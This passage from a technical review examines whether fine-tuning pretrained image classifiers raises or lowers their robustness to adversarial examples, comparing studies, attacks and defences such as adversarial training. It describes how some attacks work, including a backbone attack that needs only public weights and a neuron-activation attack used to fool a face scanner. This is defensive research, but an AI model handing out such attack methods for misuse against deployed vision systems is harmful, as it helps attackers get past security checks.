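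The theory would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar fragile patterns, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern misleads every network that relies on it. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that produces adversarial examples without useful features.

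Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how real non-robust features are. They built versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them with and without labels. One method without labels was contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. With this method, networks trained on the robust version reached 79.1% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary images, while those trained on the non-robust version reached 43.3%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. This is a serious objection to treating these features as general properties of the photographs. It matters less for Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which assumes only that ImageNet training teaches a network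 fragile patterns and that fine-tuning fails to remove them.

### Tracing the weakness back to ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues compared internal representations to find out how much of the ImageNet network remains after fine-tuning. They ran the same images through two networks and recorded each network's neuron activity. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of neurons in one network that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other, and took the average correlation as a similarity score. On most datasets, the fine-tuned model was more similar to the ImageNet model than to the model trained from scratch on the same task as the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned and scratch models were more alike in the early layers, which respond to edges and simple textures, than over the whole feature extractor.

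This is expected when the extractor starts from ImageNet weights and usually trains at a low learning rate. The comparison shows that much of the original network remains, but it can't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

Zhang and colleagues' second tool was the universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed pattern that pushes most images into a chosen class when an attacker adds it to them. They trained a separate network to generate these patterns for the Alphabet dataset. The pattern that made the model trained from scratch predict a given letter contained recognisable pieces of that letter, such as the edges of an A. The corresponding pattern for the fine-tuned model looked like noise. The fine-tuned model classified one of these patterns, with no letter underneath, as "A" with 100% confidence. An attacker could therefore fool the fine-tuned model with texture that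 means nothing to a person, but needed a pattern resembling a letter to fool the model trained from scratch.

They next applied the finished fine-tuned model's pattern to versions of the same network from earlier in its training. The pattern already fooled the network at a very high rate near the start. If the network had learned this weakness from the letters, the rate should have started low and risen during training.

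In the most direct test, adversarial patterns made on the ImageNet model were used against networks for the other datasets. The fine-tuned models lost a large share of their correct answers, while the models trained from scratch lost hardly any. So the fine-tuned models share a specific weakness with the ImageNet model they started from. How much of their total vulnerability this accounts for is less certain, because patterns made on the ImageNet model can't expose weaknesses particular to a model trained from scratch, which a white-box attacker would look for directly.

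Later, much larger work suggests that the inherited share is big. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 352 networks from 21 families of public pretrained networks, or backbones, using four techniques and four datasets. They made about 20,000 comparisons in which adversarial examples made on one network attacked another with the same backbone. They also devised a "backbone attack" that needs only the pretrained weights and no knowledge of the target network's task, labels or final layer. It feeds the original picture through the backbone, stores the features, then uses PGD to change the picture so that its features point in as different a direction as possible from the stored ones.

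This crude method beat a strong black-box attack that sends many queries to the target, and often came close to white-box attacks. If an attacker who sees only the backbone does nearly as well as one who sees the whole fine-tuned network, most of the exploitable weakness must already be in the backbone. But Arakelyan and colleagues compared only networks built on pretrained backbones, so their results help explain where a fine-tuned network's weakness comes from, not whether a network trained from scratch would have been less vulnerable.

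Zhang and colleagues also measured steepness, which is how quickly a network's features change as the image changes. It was 367.4 for the fine-tuned model, about 11 times the 32.9 for the model trained from scratch. In the inequality above, steeper features mean a larger ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ for the same perturbation, so the classifier needs a wider gap between its class scores to be safe.

This finding and the histograms in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, where the fine-tuned models had smaller gradients, can both be true because the two studies measured different things. The histograms show the gradient of the loss, which becomes small when a network is very confident, however steep its features are. Steepness describes the features before the final layer turns them into an answer. A network could therefore have steep features and a small loss gradient, and FGSM would do little to it until the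 steps were large or numerous enough to leave the region where it is confident.

### A rival account: fragile features from the target data

Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 231 vision transformers described earlier, suspect nearly the reverse. They hypothesize that features from pretraining are comparatively robust to attacks on the target task, and that a network learns non-robust features from the target data as it fits that data more closely.

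The evidence is how robustness changed during training. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most of the methods. Accuracy under PGD, with a budget of one brightness step, rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. If all the weakness came from the ImageNet weights, it is hard to see why further training on other photographs would make it worse.

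Still, the network's accuracy on attacked images peaked at only 25%, when training on the target data had just begun. The target data may well explain the later decline to 10%, but it can't explain why the peak was so low. The simplest reading of both studies is that fine-tuned networks have fragile features from both pretraining and the target data.

Li and colleagues back their hypothesis with a mathematical model, but the model does not support it. It is a linear classifier with d weakly predictive features, each of which leans towards the correct label by an amount η. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires η to be at least 2.33/√(k + d), where k is the number of weights that fine-tuning changes. By this formula, the more weights fine-tuning changes, the weaker the features the classifier can rely on, and the easier it is to attack. But fine-tuning in their model only doubles the weights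 it changes, and the calculation treats the doubled part as if it came from new, independent features. If k = d, every weight doubles, which doubles the classifier's score but changes none of its decisions, so the requirement has to stay at 2.33/√d. That leaves the training curves as the evidence for fragile features from the target data.

They also ask whether a feature that is fragile on the source task is necessarily fragile on the target task. Disturbing a pattern that only helps to tell trucks apart would not make a flower classifier fail. They suggest separating the two sources by tracking robustness with adversarial examples made on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with patterns from the ImageNet model is close to half of that test, and it indicates that at least some of the old patterns still affect the new task.

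### Distance, network size and the difficulty of the source task

The loss of robustness varied widely between datasets, and Zhang and colleagues examined whether the distance between the source and target datasets could explain this. They used the ImageNet model to compute features for both sets of images, then compared the features by maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two sets' averages for any function in a chosen family. Fine-tuned models tended to have higher decline ratios when their target dataset was farther from ImageNet.

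With so few datasets, the trend is only suggestive. Some datasets are also hard to classify robustly whatever the starting weights, so the increase in decline ratio from the scratch model to the fine-tuned model is a better measure of fine-tuning's effect than the fine-tuned model's ratio alone. On Food, the ratio rose by about 10 points, from 62% to 72%, while on Alphabet it rose from nearly zero to 97%. Ranking the datasets by this increase changes their order. The fine-tuned model's ratio was 70% on Flowers and 99% on CIFAR-10, but the increase was slightly larger on Flowers because the scratch model there had been so robust.

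The researchers then varied the pretrained network and the source task. Fine-tuned networks were less robust when the pretrained network had less capacity and, generally, when the source task was harder. They infer that a small network can't separate a thousand ImageNet classes by robust features alone, so it also uses non-robust features that predict the label. Fine-tuning then carries these features over to a simpler task that may not need them. The clearest example is Alphabet, where the model trained from scratch solved the task and withstood PGD on 99.92% of the images. Robust features were therefore enough for this task, but the fine-tuned network did not switch to them.

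One possible mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions, as networks often do. The directions that stand for different features overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. In their small models, adversarial inputs activated many overlapping features at once, and the average overlap was about twice as large in non-robust models as in robust ones.

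A second study, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), tested whether removing the overlap would also remove the vulnerability. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features apart, all 1,000 attacks failed at every budget. When the researchers packed more features into the same number of dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

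On this theory, a small network trained on a hard source task should be especially vulnerable because it has to fit many features into few dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was. A fine-tuned network that keeps most of the old arrangement of features would also keep their overlaps. Neither superposition study compared scratch models with fine-tuned ones, so the connection between superposition and the robustness of fine-tuned networks remains a conjecture.

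Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this theory to the one about non-robust features. He trained a toy network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. 30 of the features were strong, to represent robust features, and 70 were weak. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 at two of those levels. This result is partly built into the setup. The weak features were 1/30 the size of the strong ones, so dropping one adds only about 1/900 as much to the squared error, and any pressure to drop features would remove the weak ones first.

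### An attack through the pretrained network

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2021), in *Renofeation*, also found that networks trained from random weights are more robust than fine-tuned ones, though less accurate. But they used a different attack, which was not white-box on the target network, so their result is at most indirect support for Zhang and colleagues' finding.

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack on networks fine-tuned from a public one. The attacker knows which public network the engineer started from, but has no access to the finished network, its training data or its list of classes. The attack exploits the final layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. Normally many features contribute to the sum, but one very large feature can outweigh the rest.

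The attacker therefore selects one neuron in the last layer of the public feature extractor and adjusts an image by gradient descent until that neuron is very active and the others are at zero or below. The target network predicts whichever class gives that neuron the greatest weight. For example, if two classes give it weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and the neuron's value is 50, their scores are 25 and 15. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then makes the first class about 22,000 times as likely as the second. If the first neuron doesn't produce the class the attacker wants, the attacker tries another neuron. In tests on a face-recognition network with 4,096 such neurons, Rezaei and Liu needed only a few attempts to trigger any one class. They started from a blank image because they were trying to get past a face scanner, and the image didn't have to look like anyone.

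Rezaei and Liu designed the attack for networks in which only the last layers are new. Chin and colleagues showed that it also works on fully fine-tuned networks. They used PGD on the last feature layer of the pretrained network and let each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 brightness steps. Changes of that size are easily visible, and the limit is about 200 times the main one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

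The attacker computes every gradient on the pretrained network rather than the target, so it is unsurprising that models trained from scratch do well. In a network that began from different random weights, no neuron corresponds to the one whose activation the attacker has increased, so there is no particular reason to expect the altered image to cause the intended error. The experiment gives a sound reason to worry about public starting weights, because they help an attacker who can't access the finished network. But it doesn't measure how the models trained from scratch would fare against FGSM computed from their own gradients.

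Of the two studies that favour models trained from scratch, only Zhang and colleagues' contradicts the claim that fine-tuning improves robustness to white-box FGSM. The other does not conflict with *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which reports the same weakness alongside the gain under white-box FGSM.

Chin and colleagues proposed noisy feature distillation, which is meant to keep the accuracy of fine-tuning without the inherited weakness. The new network starts from random weights instead of the pretrained ones and trains on the labelled target images. A second term in the loss pulls its features towards those that the pretrained network produces for the same images.

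Copying the features exactly might bring back the fragile ones, so the method makes the copying imprecise. Dropout switches off random activations during training, which keeps the network from depending on any one of them. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average over several points in training. Chin and colleagues report clean accuracy competitive with fine-tuning and much better resistance to the attack that uses the pretrained network.

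The method probably works because the second loss term compares the two networks only on training images. It requires them to agree about a normal photograph of a flower, but doesn't directly constrain how the new network responds to one that an attacker has altered. If so, a network can learn much of what makes ImageNet features accurate without the weaknesses it would inherit from copied weights. An attacker with access to the distilled network's own gradients might still find other weaknesses, since adversarial examples made on another network are much easier to resist than a white-box attack.

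## The case that the gain is higher accuracy, not robustness

A network can gain adversarial accuracy without becoming harder to fool, because if it classifies more clean images correctly, more images can survive an attack. In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) argue that transfer learning helps by increasing clean accuracy, and they reject the earlier view that robustness passes directly from the source task to the target task.

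Their study covers 12 target tasks with different amounts of training data, and networks pretrained with labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). It examines empirical robustness, which is accuracy under actual attacks, and certified robustness, which rests on a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget can alter the predicted label. A guarantee is useful only if that label is correct, so clean accuracy limits both kinds of robustness.

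Vaishnavi and colleagues wanted to find out when transfer learning helps to produce robust networks from few labels, since the usual methods for training such networks need a lot of data. Low accuracy is a common obstacle in this setting. According to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network with a robust objective hinders its early adaptation to the new task. On difficult tasks or at large perturbation budgets, the final performance can be so low that the transfer has arguably failed, and the network then makes few correct predictions that could withstand an attack.

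The 2020 and 2023 studies consider engineers who fine-tune on clean images without training for robustness. The accuracy explanation may not apply to their networks, but the published accuracies are enough to test much of it.

### How much of the 2020 gain accuracy explains

Call the share of a network's correct answers that survive an attack its survival rate, S. It equals one minus the decline ratio. If C is clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy is A = C × S, and the gap between a fine-tuned model (f) and a scratch model (s) splits into two terms:

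A_f − A_s = (C_f − C_s) × S_s + C_f × (S_f − S_s)

The first term is the gain the fine-tuned model would get if its extra correct answers survived the attack at the scratch model's rate. The second is the gain from a higher survival rate.

In the test with 50 target images in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the scratch model scored 91.59% on clean images and 71.48% under FGSM, and the fine-tuned model scored 96.58% and 85.52%. If the FGSM figures are shares of the whole test set, 78.0% of the scratch model's correct answers survive the attack, compared with 88.5% of the fine-tuned model's. Higher clean accuracy then directly explains 4.99 × 0.780, or about 3.9 points, of the 14.04-point gain (28%), and the higher survival rate explains the other 10.1 points or so. The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. If the extra correct answers survive at the fine-tuned model's rate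 instead, accuracy explains 4.4 points.

The conclusion changes if the researchers counted only the images that each network had classified correctly before the attack. In that case, 71.48% and 85.52% are already survival rates, and clean accuracy doesn't directly explain any of the gap. The paper describes attacking correctly predicted images, which suggests this reading but doesn't settle it, because a program can skip images that are already wrong and still divide by the whole test set. Anyone can check by running HKUST-KnowComp's released code with eps set to 0, which leaves every image unchanged. The result will be the clean accuracy if the program divides by all test images, or 100% if it divides by only the correctly classified ones.

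On either count, most of the gain comes from the survival rate. The same is true of Mahmood and colleagues' conventional ResNet-50 and its pretrained counterpart on ImageNet. Their adversarial accuracies over all validation images are about 8.8% and 22.9%, and the pretrained network's higher clean accuracy directly accounts for only 0.6 points of that 14.1-point difference.

### More accurate and easier to fool

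The 2023 study is a harder test, because accuracy and robustness moved in opposite directions. On Pets, Zhang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 29.16 points but lowered accuracy under FGSM by 11.9 points. The share of correct answers that survived the attack was 63.0% for the model trained from scratch and 29.2% for the fine-tuned model. If that share had stayed at 63.0%, the gain in clean accuracy would have raised adversarial accuracy by 18.4 points. The lower survival rate therefore reduced adversarial accuracy by 30.3 points, and the gain in clean accuracy offset more than half of that reduction.

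On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was equal, the lower survival rate accounts for nearly all of the loss under FGSM. Zhang and colleagues compare pretraining in such cases to data poisoning, where a network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but makes errors when particular patterns appear.

This evidence is consistent with the findings of Vaishnavi and colleagues. They explain where the benefit of transfer learning comes from when there is one, and a network can become more accurate without that benefit. But the evidence rules out the stronger claim that fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch differ under attack only because they differ in accuracy.

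Li and colleagues saw robustness rise and then fall during fine-tuning with all seven methods they tested, and the trade-off appeared within the first three passes over the data. The early rise also supports the accuracy explanation, which predicts it because a new final layer starts with no information about the target classes, but the later decline must have some other cause.

### When the decline ratio misleads

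The decline ratio adjusts for clean accuracy by dividing by it, but it still compares the two networks on different images. The images a weak network classifies correctly may be mostly easy ones, which also tend to be harder to attack, while a better network also classifies many difficult images correctly.

Suppose a test set has 60 easy images and 40 hard ones. The model trained from scratch classifies only the easy images correctly, and it still gets 48 of them right under attack. The fine-tuned model classifies all 60 easy images and 30 of the hard ones correctly, and it still gets 54 of those easy images and 9 of those hard ones right under attack.

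| | Scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 48% | 63% |
| Decline ratio | 20% | 30% |
| Easy images that survive | 80% | 90% |

The scratch model is more robust by decline ratio, but the fine-tuned model resists the attack better across the images that the scratch model classified correctly beforehand. The fine-tuned model's ratio is worse only because it also classified harder images correctly, by a narrow margin.

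This objection applies to the 2023 results. On Pets and Flowers, the scratch models correctly classified only about 61% of the clean images, compared with about 90% and 92% for the fine-tuned models. If those images were unusually easy, the scratch models' low decline ratios would be weak evidence that they were robust.

### Images that both networks classify correctly

The remedy is to find the clean test images that both networks classify correctly, then compare the share of those images that each still classifies correctly under attack. This excludes images that only one network classifies correctly, and it tests both networks on the same mix of easy and hard images.

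An exact comparison needs the result for each image, but the published percentages set limits. On Flowers, the scratch model classified 61.29% of the test images correctly and the fine-tuned model 91.98%, so both must have been right on at least 61.29 + 91.98 − 100 = 53.27% of them. FGSM at half a brightness step made the scratch model misclassify another 6.09% of the test images. Even if all of those were shared images, it still classified at least 47.18 out of 53.27, or 88.6%, of the shared images correctly. The fine-tuned model classified 39.00% of the test images correctly under attack, so even if all of those were shared, it was still right on at most 73.2% of the shared images. These assumptions are the least favourable to the scratch model, since a larger overlap would widen the gap between the two limits.

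The same arithmetic for all seven datasets, using Zhang and colleagues' FGSM results at half a brightness step, gives:

| Dataset | Smallest possible overlap | Scratch keeps at least | Fine-tuned keeps at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 50.4% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| NICO | 75.6% | 61.1% | 51.6% |
| Flowers | 53.3% | 88.6% | 73.2% |
| Cars | 55.8% | 60.0% | 44.9% |
| Food | 53.5% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
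| Alphabet | 99.9% | 99.9% | 75.9% |

On six of the seven datasets, the scratch model must have kept more of the shared images, whichever images those were. On Food, the limits also allow the opposite ranking. So easy images can't explain away the harm that Zhang and colleagues found, at least under this attack. The calculation assumes that each network's clean and FGSM figures come from the same training run, which may not be true.

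The 2020 gain also remains when the comparison covers only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack. With 50 target images, these must make up at least 88.17% of the clean test set. Under FGSM, the fine-tuned model still classified at least 87.4% of them correctly, and the scratch model at most 81.1%. If the paper's FGSM figures cover only images classified correctly before the attack, these limits become 84.1% and 74.3%, so the fine-tuned model still does better.

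A reader can quickly apply this test to any pair of published results by comparing the lead under attack with the other network's error rate on clean images. Images that the other network misclassified before the attack can account for part of the lead, but no more than that error rate. A larger lead must therefore come partly from shared images. In the 50-image test, the lead was 14.04 points, which exceeds the scratch model's clean error rate of 8.41%. For the transfer from SVHN to MNIST, the lead was 34.10 points, so it passes if the scratch model classified more than 65.9% of the clean digits correctly and the percentages cover the whole test set.

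### Accuracy and the margin for error

Comparing two networks only on shared images, which both classify correctly, removes the advantage of having more correct answers, but one network can still have larger margins on those images. A network's margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is right when the margin is positive, and it stays right under attack when the margin is larger than the amount the attack takes away. If fine-tuning raised the margin on every image by the same amount, clean accuracy and the survival rate would both go up, even on shared images, although the attack would move the scores as far as before.

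We can roughly estimate how much this could matter in the 50-image test by assuming that each network's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that FGSM lowers every margin by the same amount. The scratch model's clean accuracy of 91.59% then corresponds to an average margin of 1.38, and its 71.48% under attack to 0.57, so the attack lowers margins by 0.81. The fine-tuned model's clean accuracy of 96.58% corresponds to an average margin of 1.82. Subtracting 0.81 leaves 1.01, which gives a predicted adversarial accuracy of 84.4%, compared with the actual 85.52%.

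In this model, larger margins explain 12.9 of the 14.04 points, and the fine-tuned network is only slightly less sensitive to the attack than the scratch network. If the published figures cover only correctly classified images, the model explains about 11.4 points. One pair of networks can't show that the model's assumptions are right, and real attacks lower some margins much more than others. Still, the calculation makes the accuracy explanation considerably more plausible for the 2020 study than the direct share of 3.9 points alone would. The explanation also fits the small loss gradients in that study's histograms, since large margins make a network confident and its loss gradients small.

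The same model fails badly on the 2023 results. For Pets, it predicts that the fine-tuned network would classify 76% of the images correctly under FGSM, but the actual figure was 26.25%. Those networks must have become so much more sensitive to small changes that the added sensitivity outweighed their better margins.

Whether a larger margin counts as robustness depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer choosing which of the two networks to deploy cares only that more images are still classified correctly under attack. A researcher who wants to know whether pretraining gives a network more stable features would treat the margin as a confounder, and the best way to remove it is to compare networks with equal clean accuracy.

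Davchev and colleagues' scratch and fully fine-tuned networks happen to meet that condition, as do the CIFAR-10 and Alphabet pairs in the 2023 study. As Vaishnavi and colleagues' explanation predicts, fine-tuning did not improve adversarial accuracy in any of these pairs without also improving clean accuracy. But all of them had plenty of target data, so they don't show what would happen with a few dozen labels. An experimenter could test that case by stopping fine-tuning once the network matches the scratch model's clean accuracy, although Li and colleagues' curves indicate that early stopping may itself change robustness.

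The other half of Vaishnavi and colleagues' claim, that robustness does not pass directly from source to target, is more doubtful when the source network is robust. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that new networks can inherit robustness from a robust source network. Hua (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found that linear probing preserves the robustness of a robustly pretrained network particularly well, and that on some datasets it beats full fine-tuning. Linear probing leaves the source network's features unchanged, so this result would be hard to explain if the source contributed only accuracy. Hua also found a strong correlation between accuracy after transfer and robustness, so both explanations can be true. The main comparisons in the 2020 and 2023 studies used ordinarily trained source networks, which had little robustness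 to pass on.

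## The case that adversarial training, not fine-tuning, decides robustness

Ordinary models fail alike, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned, when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. Davchev and colleagues ran PGD at that budget on a ResNet-56 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on three versions fine-tuned from CIFAR-100, and all four had 0.0% accuracy. Some researchers conclude that ordinary pretraining gives a network no useful robustness, and that the choice between random and pretrained weights matters less than whether the network was trained on attacked images, during pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

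A test on which every network scores zero can't rank them, and Zhang and colleagues did find large differences between networks at half a brightness step. But for an engineer who expects a serious attacker, choosing the better of two networks helps little if both fail against that attacker.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

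min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the engineer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it by attacking each batch of images using the network's current weights, usually with seven or ten steps of PGD. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The program computes a new attack for the next batch using the updated weights, so learning to resist one fixed set of perturbations isn't enough.

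Adversarial training should discourage non-robust features. Relying on such a feature lowers the loss in ordinary training, but in adversarial training the feature usually points to the wrong class by the time the network receives the image, so relying on it raises the loss and the updates shrink its influence. The network stops using some patterns that help on unaltered images, which is one reason adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on those images.

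Adversarial training also takes longer, since every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed 40 passes over Caltech256 with a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours on clean images and 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD. Linear probing went from 0.71 hours to 11.98, because PGD has to backpropagate through the whole network even when training updates only the last layer.

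### The first large gain from adversarial pretraining

This position goes back to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019). They used a 28-10 wide residual network, the larger of the two architectures in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, and attacked it with 20 iterations of PGD, with a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel. The model trained from scratch had 100 passes of adversarial training. The pretrained model first had adversarial training on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then five passes of adversarial training on the target data with all weights free to change. The table gives accuracy in percent.

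| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training accounts for the first 45.8 points of accuracy under attack, and starting from a pretrained network adds 11.6. Higher clean accuracy can't explain the added 11.6 points, because the two adversarially trained networks are almost equally accurate on clean images. The pretrained start lowers the decline ratio, the share of clean accuracy lost under attack, from 47.5% to 34.1%.

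Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining gave substantial robustness only when it used an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct label. Pretraining without an adversary or against a targeted attack, which pushes each image towards a particular wrong class, gave no substantial robustness, though they give no figures for these variants. If those networks were also fine-tuned for only five passes at a low learning rate, they had little time to acquire robustness that pretraining had not supplied.

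The most likely reason for the gain is more data. The scratch network classified every attacked training image correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images, so it had enough capacity but too few examples to generalise from. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem describes this shortage, and here images from another dataset relieved it, even though many showed different things. When the researchers removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with smaller networks, adversarial accuracy fell by only 1.04 points.

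### Which stage of training matters

Hendrycks and colleagues' table doesn't include ordinary pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning. Davchev and colleagues tested this combination, among others, by pretraining ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10, with ordinary or adversarial training at each stage. Their adversarial training averages the loss on clean images and on images attacked with seven-step PGD. In the results below, fine-tuning updated all the weights, and both attacks could change pixel values by up to about 8 brightness steps.

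| Training on CIFAR-100 | Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scratch) | Ordinary | 92.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 92.6% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Ordinary | 91.4% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| None (scratch) | PGD | 83.9% | 45.4% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 81.5% | 45.6% | 39.2% |
| PGD | PGD | 82.6% | 47.7% | 41.3% |

Switching from ordinary to adversarial training on the target task raised accuracy under FGSM by 25 to 28 points, whatever the starting weights. Changing the starting weights while keeping the target training the same changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Fine-tuning itself therefore hardly changes robustness to FGSM for these networks at this budget.

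The PGD column gives less support to the claim that ordinary pretraining contributes nothing. After adversarial training on the target, the network that started from ordinary pretraining scored 3.1 points higher than the one trained from scratch, and the network that started from robust pretraining scored 5.2 points higher. Ordinary pretraining, which used no attacked images, therefore gave more than half of the benefit of robust pretraining. Both differences are small and appear to come from single training runs, so the 3.1-point gain could be partly chance.

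The third row shows a risk of fine-tuning a downloaded robust network. Full fine-tuning on clean images removed all of the source network's robustness, leaving it with the same score as a network trained without adversarial examples.

### How a robust network passes on its robustness

The loss of robustness depends on how much of the network is retrained. Davchev and colleagues fine-tuned a PGD-trained network on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under PGD was 12.0% when they retrained only the last layer, 12.5% when they retrained the last block, and 0.0% when they retrained every layer. Accuracy on clean images rose across the same three settings, from 64.9% to 84.6% to 91.4%.

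*Adversarially robust transfer learning* traces the robustness to the feature extractor. The study divided an adversarially trained wide residual network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights and retrained them on clean images from the same dataset. Retraining only the blocks nearest the output did not reduce robustness, but resetting more blocks made it drop suddenly. The final layers can therefore learn from clean images alone without losing robustness, if the features they receive are stable.

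The same holds across datasets, with some loss. The researchers froze a robust CIFAR-100 extractor and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network scored 17.70% under 20 steps of PGD at 8 brightness steps, compared with 0.00% for one built on an ordinary extractor. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 72.05% compared with 83.05%. Transferring from a robust ImageNet network gave 22.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 5 brightness steps, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gave the same architecture 53.11%.

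The order changed on small subsets of CIFAR-100, where clean training on top of the frozen robust ImageNet features beat adversarial fine-tuning both on clean images and under attack. As the number of images per class grew, adversarial fine-tuning became the more robust option. This is probably because a few dozen images are too few to learn robust features from, even with strong attacks during training, while a single new layer needs little data. Robustness transferred from the pretrained network therefore matters most when labels are scarce, as for an engineer with 50 labels in the 2020 study.

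Freezing the whole extractor is a blunt way to keep its robustness. The same researchers also let all the weights change but added a penalty for moving away from the source network's features:

loss = L(x, y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖

Here f₀ is the robust source extractor and f is the one being trained. λ controls the trade-off. At λ = 10⁻⁷, the penalty is negligible, and the network scored 89.07% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.61% under PGD. At λ = 0.005, it scored 79.35% and 17.61%, so it matched the frozen network's robustness and was about 7 points more accurate on clean images. The penalty compares features only on clean images, which by itself does little to ensure that they match on attacked ones. It probably works because the weights start out robust and the penalty keeps them from changing much.

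Nern and colleagues turned the dependence on features into a bound. For each image, find the permitted change that moves the features furthest, and average that distance over a dataset. They call the result the adversarial sensitivity score, S. For a linear layer with class weights wᵢ and the usual cross-entropy loss,

average rise in loss under attack ≤ 2 · (largest ‖wᵢ‖) · S.

The bound is loose. For a robust CIFAR-100 network with a new last layer for CIFAR-10, S was 0.98 and the largest weight norm was 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. S is more useful as a forecast, because an engineer can compute it from unlabelled target images before training anything. For a robust ImageNet network, S was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, a set of scene photographs, where linear probing reached 85.3% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to ImageNet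 size, S was 15.7 and accuracy under attack was 15.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, S was 53.2 and accuracy under attack was zero. Evidently, a network that is robust on photographs can be fragile on images unlike those it trained on.

Full fine-tuning does not always erase inherited robustness, although it did in Davchev and colleagues' networks, so the advice to freeze has limits. From the CIFAR-100 source, linear probing kept 42.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, while full fine-tuning kept only 3.9%. From the ImageNet source, whose frozen features were unstable on these images, full fine-tuning reached 38.4% and probing 15.8%. Probing first and then fine-tuning everything reached 44.5%.

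### Whether the starting network has to be robust

Most public pretrained networks were not trained on adversarial images. An engineer can still train one adversarially on the target task, and the evidence on how well this works has changed since 2024.

Hua compared six fine-tuning methods, from linear probing to full fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the attacker can exploit all the weights, but the engineer can change only some of them. Starting from an ordinary ImageNet network, every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20% accuracy on Caltech256 under PGD at 8 brightness steps, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Full fine-tuning did best from that starting point. Starting from a robust network improved all six methods on both datasets, for both architectures. Starting from CLIP, an ordinary network trained on a much larger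 collection to match pictures with their captions, did not provide the same benefit.

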